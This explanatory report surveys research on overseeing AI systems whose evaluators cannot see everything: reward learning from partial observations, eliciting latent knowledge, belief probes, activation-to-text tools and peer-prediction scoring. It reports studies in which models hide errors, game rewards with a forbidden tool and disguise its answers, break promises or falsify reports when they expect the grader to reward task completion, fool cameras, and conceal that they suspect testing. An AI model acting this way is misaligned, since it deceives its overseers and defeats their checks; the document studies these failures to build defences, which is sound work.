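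Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators, using two versions each of the NumPy and CUDA examples. Ordinary training chose a suboptimal policy in all four cases. With NumPy, it stopped after Python when evaluators were 90% sure that silence meant success, and produced long logs that they disliked when they were only 10% sure. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found the best policy in three cases. In the fourth, the CUDA version with a 50% chance of success, it still hid errors because of the ambiguity. The other CUDA version was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attributed the training's success there to luck.

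This test was easier than real training because the reward model received the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible attempts, whereas real trainers have a limited number of noisy choices and far more possible attempts. Correcting for beliefs can also make behaviour worse. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than uncorrected training.

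### Modelling what evaluators believe

The correction requires someone to know B. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the return function, but what counts as small depends on the case. For example, if the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a quiet log means success and the designers assume 10%, the designers will estimate the difference between success and failure at 1 point instead of 2.

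Evaluators of a complex system don't have beliefs about everything it did. Someone who reviews a program might form an opinion on whether it works, is simple and is safe, but not on every step the computer takes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of such features. Its model requires both how strongly each feature is present in what happened and how strongly the evaluator thinks it is present.

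In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code. One works but has a security vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice. The other three have no vulnerabilities, so the ratings contain no information about how bad a vulnerability is, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits them perfectly. Ordinary training would make a different mistake by treating the ratings as if the evaluator had seen the vulnerability and didn't mind it.

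Adding a fifth piece of code solves the problem if that code also works but has a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. The designers can then learn how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities by comparing its rating with that of the code whose vulnerability the evaluator missed. The evaluator never needs to notice the missed vulnerability, but the designers must know that the evaluator missed it.

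Designers who don't know the evaluators' exact beliefs can use a broader model that covers the true one, which means it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. For example, they might include code length as a feature in case evaluators care about it. If evaluators don't, its weight will be zero. *Modeling Human Beliefs* proves that if the broader model leaves no ambiguity, any return function that fits the ratings under it is correct. However, a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so evaluators may have to judge a wider variety of code.

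The proposal for real systems is to take the features, and the evaluator's beliefs about them, from the internal workings of a large AI model. It is an open question whether this would cover what people believe. Li and colleagues object that earlier methods need designers to specify beliefs by hand, which doesn't extend to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. Covering models are meant to avoid this, but they can't do so entirely. At one extreme, a model could have a single feature called "goodness", but anyone who knew how much goodness each attempt contained would not need feedback.

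### Acting well under every reward that fits

If ambiguity remains, the system still has to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the feedback and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest loss in the worst case:

minimise over x the maximum over r of L(r, x)

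Here x is the choice, r is any reward that fits, and L is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. For planning, L is how much worse x does under r than the best plan for r.

Suppose the designers of the assistant with the quick and careful installations know B, that a visible failure is worth −1, and that every outcome is worth between −1 and 1. A hidden failure could then be worth anything from −1 to 1, and as its value rises across that range, the value of a success falls from 1 to 0.5. If hidden failures are as bad as possible, the quick installation is 1 point worse than the careful one. If they are as good as possible, the careful installation is 0.45 points worse than the quick one. The robust choice is therefore the careful installation, whereas uncorrected training led to the quick one.

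Lazzati and Metelli demonstrate the idea in a simulation of a person who likes some objects on a road more than others. The task was to estimate, from six pieces of feedback, how much the person preferred always steering right to always steering left. Estimates from the rewards that fit the feedback ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't show which way the person preferred to steer. The robust estimate is the middle of that range, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. The true value was 0.39.

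The guarantee depends on the true reward being in the set, and feedback from evaluators who can't see everything may lead designers to exclude it. If evaluators prefer a hidden failure to a visible one and designers take this preference at face value, the designers will rule out every reward under which hiding a failure makes it worse. The system will then guard against the wrong possibilities. Designers therefore need a correct model of what evaluators see before they can rely on robust choice.

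### How evaluators really choose

The formula for choices requires evaluators to be very consistent. Someone who prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no return function fits. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't choose this consistently or calculate averages over everything that might have happened. They call the assumption optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. This is plausible for the warning, since an inconsistent evaluator is unlikely to be harder to mislead, but it is less reassuring for the correction, which uses the formula to infer values from choices.

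People may also choose for reasons other than the ones trainers care about. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to three AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have chosen reasonably, because they wanted to feel understood, but a trainer who took their choices as a measure of good advice would be misled.

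Sometimes evaluators see the whole conversation but not its consequences. A user can read a whole recommendation, for example, and still misjudge how it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from the problem Lang and colleagues study, in which value depends only on what happens during the interaction.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked undermining users' own judgement or control over their decisions. It compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in these conversations with the share across all rated conversations. Users tended to rate the risky conversations favourably, at least in the short term, so a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to encourage such conversations. The comparison can't show that the risky parts caused the approval, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated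 a different reply.

To test the effect of training more directly, Li and colleagues gave three small language models questions to answer by searching and a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. They rewarded the models for succeeding at the task without checking how they succeeded.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool before training | Used it after training | Correct without the tool, before | Correct without the tool, after |
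|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100% | 33.2% | 0% |

This is what the theory predicts when evaluators see only the answer. The models disguised the tool's answers as ordinary search results in only 5–15% of cases. The experiment can't show how often such shortcuts arise in ordinary training, because Li and colleagues deliberately included this one. Training did not always increase deception. In a role-playing test, the share of deceptive answers changed little in two models and fell from 69% to 31% in the third, although these estimates are imprecise.

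Training may also make a model's honesty depend more on what it thinks the evaluator wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of one model from early and late in its reinforcement learning. Some copies of each believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders demanded honesty, and others believed the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke it only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but the gap between its two rates was much larger. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report. A model like this could behave well wherever it expected the evaluator to reward honesty, and its good behavior there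 would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Giving evaluators better evidence would help more directly than modelling their beliefs better. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easy judgements based on partial information with a few more demanding ones based on full information. In the installation example, suppose evaluators inspect the computer itself after a random fifth of quiet logs. On average, they then value the quick installation at 0.44 and the careful one at 0.51, so training should favour the careful one even though most hidden failures still go unnoticed. For things that are too difficult to inspect even occasionally, Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the system about what they can't see. That would help only if the system's answers reflected the information it had, rather than what the evaluator would believe.

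## Asking a trained model about facts its trainers cannot check

An evaluator who reads only a log that shows no errors could ask the assistant whether it hid any. But developers have to train the assistant to answer such questions, and they can grade only the answers they can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a model to report what it has worked out about things its trainers can't see. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee honest answers.

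### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and machines that its owner can't work out how to operate them. The owner trains an AI system to do it. Its predictor takes the pictures from a camera so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Its planner searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

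People can understand a short plan, such as shutting a door on a thief. But the planner may find a plan with thousands of steps that nobody can understand. Suppose that in this plan, the machines cover the camera with a screen showing the diamond on its pedestal. People who watch the predicted video will rate this plan highly too.

Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on the owner installing more cameras, because this may stop working against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also think it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

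Instead, the owner could ask the AI what is happening. If the screen will show a recording of the diamond after a theft, the predictor has to account for the screen, or it would wrongly predict a picture of an empty pedestal. Its calculations must therefore reflect the tampering somehow. This argument is weaker if the plan leaves a perfect glass copy on the pedestal. The predictor can then forecast the pictures without distinguishing glass from diamond, so it may have no information about the swap to extract.

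To ask questions, the owner adds a reporter, a second output that answers them using the predictor's calculations about what is going on. People can check its answers about simpler scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, but not about plans they don't understand. The owner trains the reporter on the simpler scenes and hopes that it will also answer correctly about those plans.

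### Two reporters with the same score

Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. One reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, could find the diamond among the predictor's coordinates and convert its position into the person's terms. Another, the human simulator, could work out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

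| Scene | Is the diamond there? | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the diamond up a sleeve and the person misses it | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A screen shows the camera a perfect recording | No | Yes | No | Yes |

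If training includes only scenes like the first two, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, no matter how many such scenes are added. Their answers differ only when the planner finds something like the screen. If the owner has the human simulator by then, asking it questions adds nothing, and the planner again scores best by fooling people.

Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse, as they did for the AI that learned what counts as building a bridge. Suppose each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99.9%. Over 10,000 correctly labelled questions, each has a total log loss of about 10 nats. If people got five of those labels wrong, in scenes like the one with the sleeve, the direct translator would lose 6.9 nats on each and its total would rise to about 45, while the human simulator would repeat the mistakes and stay at about 10. Training would therefore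 favour the human simulator. The owner can discard labels that seem doubtful, but that wouldn't remove these five, because the people who wrote them felt certain.

Christiano and colleagues judge a training method by whether they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. They describe one here, but it doesn't show how often training would produce the human simulator in practice.

### The weather reporter

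Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to state the problem. These diagrams represent variables as shapes, joined by arrows from cause to effect. Circles stand for events, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for the utility that training rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

In the main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather. The diagram has arrows to its answer from the question and from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. It also has arrows from sunshine to these measurements, because sunshine affects them. Nobody measures sunshine directly, so there is no arrow from it to the training reward. The developers can reward a correct answer about the temperature because they have the reading, but they have to guess whether an answer about sunshine is correct.

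Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. Suppose the weather reporter thinks there is an 80% chance that the sun was shining and answers "sunny", but the day was overcast. Its answer was honest but not truthful. The same answer would be honest whether the reporter was 51% or 99% sure, so honesty in this sense doesn't require it to reveal its doubts.

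If developers always knew the truth, they could encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. Suppose a true answer gets one point and a reporter assigns an 80% probability to sunshine. Its expected score is 0.8 for saying "sunny" and 0.2 for saying "not sunny", so giving its best guess is also the best way to score. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest answers are always truthful if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. Rewards can fail to encourage honesty when the people who mark the answers can be wrong.

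Their first theorem covers mistakes that an agent can learn to predict. Suppose the developers assume that every hot, dry day is sunny, but the reporter has learned from other data that hot, dry days without wind are usually hazy and only 30% of them are sunny. The honest answer for a hot, dry, windless day is then "not sunny", but the developers always mark that answer wrong and "sunny" right.

The theorem applies to robustly capable agents, which choose the best policy for their reward even when conditions change. For example, such an agent would stop relying on a wind gauge after learning that the gauge had jammed. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call such a dishonest agent an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator it imitates need not be human.

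Random mistakes don't necessarily do this. If the developers misread one answer in ten at random, a reporter that is certain of sunshine still averages 0.9 points for reporting it and 0.1 for denying it.

The second theorem covers an evaluator who is always right in training but would make mistakes elsewhere. Suppose the developers leave out the hot, windless days and ask only about weather they can judge correctly. An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator then both get perfect scores. If training might produce any agent that does best under the training conditions, it might produce the simulator, which will call the hazy days sunny when someone asks about them later. The same could happen to a model that learns from an engineer's perfect labels on simple programs and is later asked about bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

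Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that only answer questions, such as the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others have proposed.

### Does training prefer one reporter to the other?

The second theorem assumes that training is indifferent between equally capable agents, which formally means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either one. Once the proof has shown that both agents get full marks, most of the conclusion follows from this assumption. The theorem rules out a guarantee against the bad outcome but does not establish how likely that outcome is. A method that produced an evaluation simulator once in a million runs would be as consistent with it as a method that always produced one.

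In practice, networks learn some solutions more easily than others. The direct translator may be easier to learn because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, while the human simulator also needs a model of how people draw conclusions. But a system trained on a lot of human writing probably already has such a model, and translation gets harder as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training more likely to produce the direct translator and argue that each is insufficient.

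Imperfect labels might outweigh even a strong preference for the direct translator. Suppose it takes 100 fewer bits to write down than the human simulator, so Solomonoff's weighting favours it by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If both reporters assign 99.9% probability to their answers, each mistaken label favours the human simulator by 999 to 1, or nearly 10 bits, so eleven mistakes would put the human simulator ahead.

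Developers who hoped to rely on such a preference could try to test for it by staging a theft that the vault's main camera misses and a hidden camera records, then asking the reporter about it. A reporter that simulates someone watching only the main camera would fail. One that passes might still be simulating the better-informed person who set the test. Such a reporter would fail only when that person was fooled too. The next section covers *evaluation-conditioned training*, which instead varies the quality of the evaluator during training.

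The theorems also assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so a question about sunshine has a clear meaning for both. This makes the negative result stronger, because honesty is hard to guarantee even in this easy case. But a method that the theorems don't rule out would still have to deal with ontology identification, the problem of finding the diamond among the predictor's coordinates.

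The other way to avoid the impossibility result is to base feedback on what happens inside the model, because the result covers only training that depends on behaviour. If developers could see that the weather reporter gave sunshine a probability of 30%, they could mark "sunny" as dishonest without checking the weather. This would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

### Reading beliefs from answers

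Researchers tried to detect tampering directly in some early experiments. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues released benchmarks in which every measurement indicates success, and a program must determine whether the success is real or something has tampered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance. Friedl and colleagues recommend similar benchmarks for testing proposed solutions.

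*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examines the more basic question of whether a model's answers reflect anything as stable as a belief. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case, they asked for three probability judgements and 13 decisions.

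Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, in one prompt the instruction was to act if the probability was above one third. In another, a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In a third, a bet would gain two points if the event happened and lose one if it didn't. A model that used the same probability each time and followed the instructions would make the same choice in all three.

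Smolin and Wilder represented the model's belief about a case as a hidden number z between 0 and 1. Like the calculation with three doctors, theirs assumes that the outputs are independent once z is given. For a decision, the chance of a "yes" follows

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are numbers fitted to each prompt. For instance, if β is 4 and α is 2.77, the model is evenly balanced when z is one third. It says yes 94% of the time when z is 0.5, and 6% of the time when z is 0.2.

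They then estimated z from some of a model's outputs and used the estimate to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the outputs. In the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the choice as a bet.

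A model's belief can also change while it reasons. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage preceded the answer. To learn what a model believed when it acted, one should therefore question it after the reasoning that led to the action, since a fresh copy without that reasoning may give a different answer.

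These results make it reasonable to speak of a capable model's beliefs, at least in decisions like these, but they don't show where the beliefs come from. A human simulator that always calculated what a person would conclude, and based all 16 outputs on that conclusion, would look just as consistent. The experiment wasn't designed to detect such a simulator, and its questions gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything.

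### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A common tool is the linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true.

A model's activations often contain the relevant information. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences of symbols from processes whose hidden state changes at random. It then compared the probability of each hidden state that probes recovered from the models with the correct probability, given by Bayes' rule. At the best layer of each model, the probes explained 83–99% of the variation in the correct probabilities. Probes fitted to shuffled or random probabilities recovered almost nothing. But a probe fitted on one process worked poorly on a very different one.

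A probe also learns from labelled examples, so it can run into the same ambiguity as the reporter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret value of 0 or 1, and then someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either.

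Jayabahu rewarded several models for playing this game and tested two kinds of probe on conversations with rivals. One kind was trained only on conversations with allies, and the other on conversations with both allies and rivals. The table gives each probe's AUC for the true value, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
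|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that Gemma still represented the truth, although the 0.006 alone might suggest that it had stopped doing so or had learned to hide it. The probe that scored 0.006 has an AUC of 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, because the prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth. In the last two rows, a probe trained in the same way mostly tracked the truth instead. A researcher could not have predicted from the allies' labels which of the two a probe would track.

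Good results on familiar cases don't show that a probe will work on unfamiliar ones either. In a related test, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different sets of instructions to deceive rivals. Under one set, two probes were each 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but when rivals replaced the allies in the same conversations, the probes' AUCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

Adding rivals to the training data worked because Jayabahu knew the secret value in those conversations too, but the SmartVault's owner can't label the scenes that matter most. The owner could stage and label scenes that would fool an ordinary viewer, but the probe would still have to generalize to tampering that fools everyone. The game's prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have found a copy of the prompt instead of a conclusion the model had reached. When the model had to infer the value, none of the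 versions Jayabahu tested deceived rivals reliably. The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not account for all of its advantage.

### Models that already withhold facts

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied existing deceptive models instead of building one. Chinese developers train models such as Qwen3 to censor topics including the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. On these topics, the models often give false answers or refuse to answer, but they sometimes give correct information, so they must have learned it.

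Casademunt and colleagues compiled 90 questions on such topics, with more than 1,500 facts to look for in the answers. They got the facts from an uncensored model and checked them with another. Three methods most reliably made two Qwen3 models more truthful: showing them truthful answers to other questions first, training them on general examples of honesty, and having them continue a document instead of replying as an assistant. One such document contained a censored AI's reply followed by the label "Unbiased AI", and the model wrote what came next. The best methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

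Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to classify their own responses as true or false, and the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run. No method removed every false response.

This is better evidence about real systems than a game with a secret value, but two features of the test made success easier. The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, and many people know the hidden facts. A model that writes as an "Unbiased AI" may be simulating a well-informed person, who could answer questions about Tiananmen Square but couldn't report a theft that no person has detected.

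### Translating activations into text

Probes need labels, and people can label only what they know. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model without labels. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

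Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents that could read the descriptions did better than those using other methods.

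No person labels anything as true or false, so training doesn't directly reward the description for matching what people believe or for being accurate. In principle, the first copy could write "the diamond looks safe" when the camera works and "the diamond seems safe" when a screen covers it. The second copy could use the difference to reconstruct the activations, but a person would take both to mean that the diamond is safe. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative to readers as training went on, which suggests that much of the information is in the words' ordinary meanings.

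Tools that translate a model's activations into text become more necessary as models do less of their reasoning in writing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are most useful for raising suspicions that someone can check in another way. If a description suggests that Claude thinks it is being tested, researchers can change the prompt and see whether its behaviour changes. If a description suggests that the diamond is gone while every camera still shows it, the owner can open the vault to check, but only if the plan has left the vault safe to open and people can tell the diamond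 from glass.

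## Scoring and training answers without a known truth

The vault's owner can sometimes open the door and look, but many answers can't be checked this way. Nobody can observe how many deaths a mask mandate would have prevented, and a restaurant has no record of its diners' enjoyment to compare with their reviews. Some proposed methods score each answer against other people's answers. Others change how an AI system represents the truth, which of its beliefs its trainers can correct, or what the trainers tell it about themselves.

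### Scoring people against one another

Suppose a website asks diners whether they liked a restaurant. The people who run it know that half of all restaurants please 70% of diners and the other half please 30%. Ann liked her meal, so she is 70% sure that she chose one of the better restaurants. The chance that the next diner, Ben, also liked his meal is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. If Ann had disliked hers, the chance would be 42%.

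*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes peer prediction, which treats Ann's review as a forecast of Ben's. If Ann says she liked the meal, the website enters a 58% forecast that Ben will say he liked it too. If she says she disliked it, the website enters 42%. It then pays her more the lower her log loss. If Ben is honest, Ann's expected loss is 0.68 nats for telling the truth and 0.73 for lying, so she can expect to earn more by telling the truth.

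The website can work out these forecasts only if it knows the diners' prior. Ann and Ben can also defeat the method by always saying they liked the food. Each then has a loss of only 0.54 nats, and the reviews contain no information.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the website to know the prior, though the diners must still share one. Each diner gives an answer and also predicts what share of diners will give each answer. The main part of the score is

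information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 60% of people say they liked the food when everyone predicted 50%, each of them scores ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. The other 40% score ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and here it takes 0.02 from everyone. The totals are 0.16 and −0.24, which average out to zero across the group.

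An honest answer has a higher expected score because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Diners who liked the food expect 58% of diners to have liked it, while those who disliked it expect 42%. In a restaurant that pleases 70% of diners, the average prediction is 53%, so "liked" scores 0.28 and "disliked" scores −0.43. In the other kind of restaurant, the two scores swap. Ann is 70% sure she is in the better kind, so she expects to score 0.07 if she tells the truth and −0.22 if she lies. Always giving the same answer no longer helps, because an answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts has an information score of zero.

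The guarantee holds for large groups in which everyone else is honest. If all the diners swapped "liked" and "disliked" in both their answers and their predictions, they would score exactly as well as honest diners.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The score rewards sincere answers, which can be wrong, but sometimes the correct answer scores higher. Suppose 60% of people in a quiz say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and predict that 90% will agree. The other 40% know that it is Canberra but realise that the mistake is common, so they predict that 70% will say Sydney. The average prediction for Sydney is 81%, far above the actual 60%, so "Sydney" scores −0.30 and "Canberra" scores 0.95. The correct answer scores higher here because the people who know it also expect many others to get it wrong.

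Suppose everyone learned geography from the same faulty atlas. They all answer Sydney and predict that everyone will, so the score is zero. The formula uses only what people report, so it gives the same reports the same scores whichever city is the capital. The three-rater calculation failed in the same way when doctors made the same errors.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward the people who best predicted an event, once its outcome is known. This doesn't work for the effect of a policy, which is counterfactual, or for events a century away. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two teams and paying each forecaster for being close to the other team's median. A forecaster who thinks the other team is careful and unbiased should expect it to arrive at the truth,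 so her best prediction of its median is her own best estimate of the right answer.

The mathematical model assumes that each forecaster receives independent information centred on the true value. If everyone's information is 20% too low, the forecasters can predict one another perfectly and still all be 20% too low.

Rewarding agreement can also reward laziness. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers agree. They win if all three say 500 million after weeks of modelling, but also if all three say zero without doing any work. Karger and colleagues show that this lazy solution disappears if one of the three is sure to do the work and the others know it.

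A forecaster might also ignore useful evidence that the other team is unlikely to have, such as an untranslated article. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Keeping the teams anonymous makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to coordinate their answers.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities whose values would be known within a month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned people to be scored against the outcomes, scored by reciprocal scoring, or not scored. A separate group consisted of 17 superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier tournaments. The table gives each group's median error relative to the unscored group's average.

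| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across the whole forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. But the people scored this way were trying to match the superforecasters, whose prizes depended on the outcomes. The method was designed for questions that can never be resolved, where nobody's prize can depend on the truth, so the experiment doesn't fully test that case.

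A second study came closer. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies or combinations. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

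The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The pooled median was 280,000 for 2020, when just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. Forecasters who underestimated deaths this much may have shared errors about the policies too, and we can't rule that out from their agreement. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The forecasters had ranked a stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the orders studied were often less strict than the one they had ranked.

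*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios and other topics that are hard to score objectively. The main reason to trust someone's forecasts about the next century is then a good record on short-term questions, such as next year's elections, which is a fairly weak reason.

### Language models that score each other

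Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to AI systems. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one of the answers is before and after reading another. The model that wrote the second answer receives

ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

so if it raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, it earns 0.69. The idea is that an informed answer helps to predict other answers, including wrong ones, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip.

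In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In tests of how well scores revealed honesty, direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

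A weak expert that can check a strong model would be very useful, but in the training experiment only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive. The theorems likewise show that a single model gains nothing by deceiving when the others are honest. They don't cover collusion, which Qiu and colleagues leave mostly to future research. The first theorem also assumes that every model has the same prior. The second relaxes this for large and diverse groups, but adding models adds little diversity if they all learned from the same text. This limitation seems serious, because the nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

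In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) turned the Bayesian truth serum into a training reward to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. They asked a model true-or-false questions while the user pressed for a particular answer. They sampled a group of responses from the model, each with an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer, and scored the responses against one another. The share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, without anyone giving the model correct answers in training.

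Mytsyk and colleagues compared four scoring methods. In theory, honesty is a stable strategy under all four, but only two reduced sycophancy, so this property may not explain why they worked. Both give higher scores to rarer answers, and the researchers conjecture that this caused the reduction.

The improvement also depends on what the model already believed, because all of the "respondents" are samples from one model and the method tries to elicit that model's own belief. The reward can train the model to point out a user's mistake if the model already believes it is a mistake. But if the model shares the user's misconception, every sample will tend to repeat it, and scoring the samples against each other won't supply the missing fact.

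### A separate variable for the truth

Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, is based on explaining why people make a claim rather than counting how many people make it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts by labelling the training data. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record that somebody said something. For example, the data would include the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but not the false claim itself.

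Whenever the data contain "someone wrote X", the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, along with others, such as that the writer was mistaken or wanted to sell something. It therefore has to give X a probability, even if nobody ever labels X as true or false. The system's predictor is meant to match the Bayesian posterior given all of these records.

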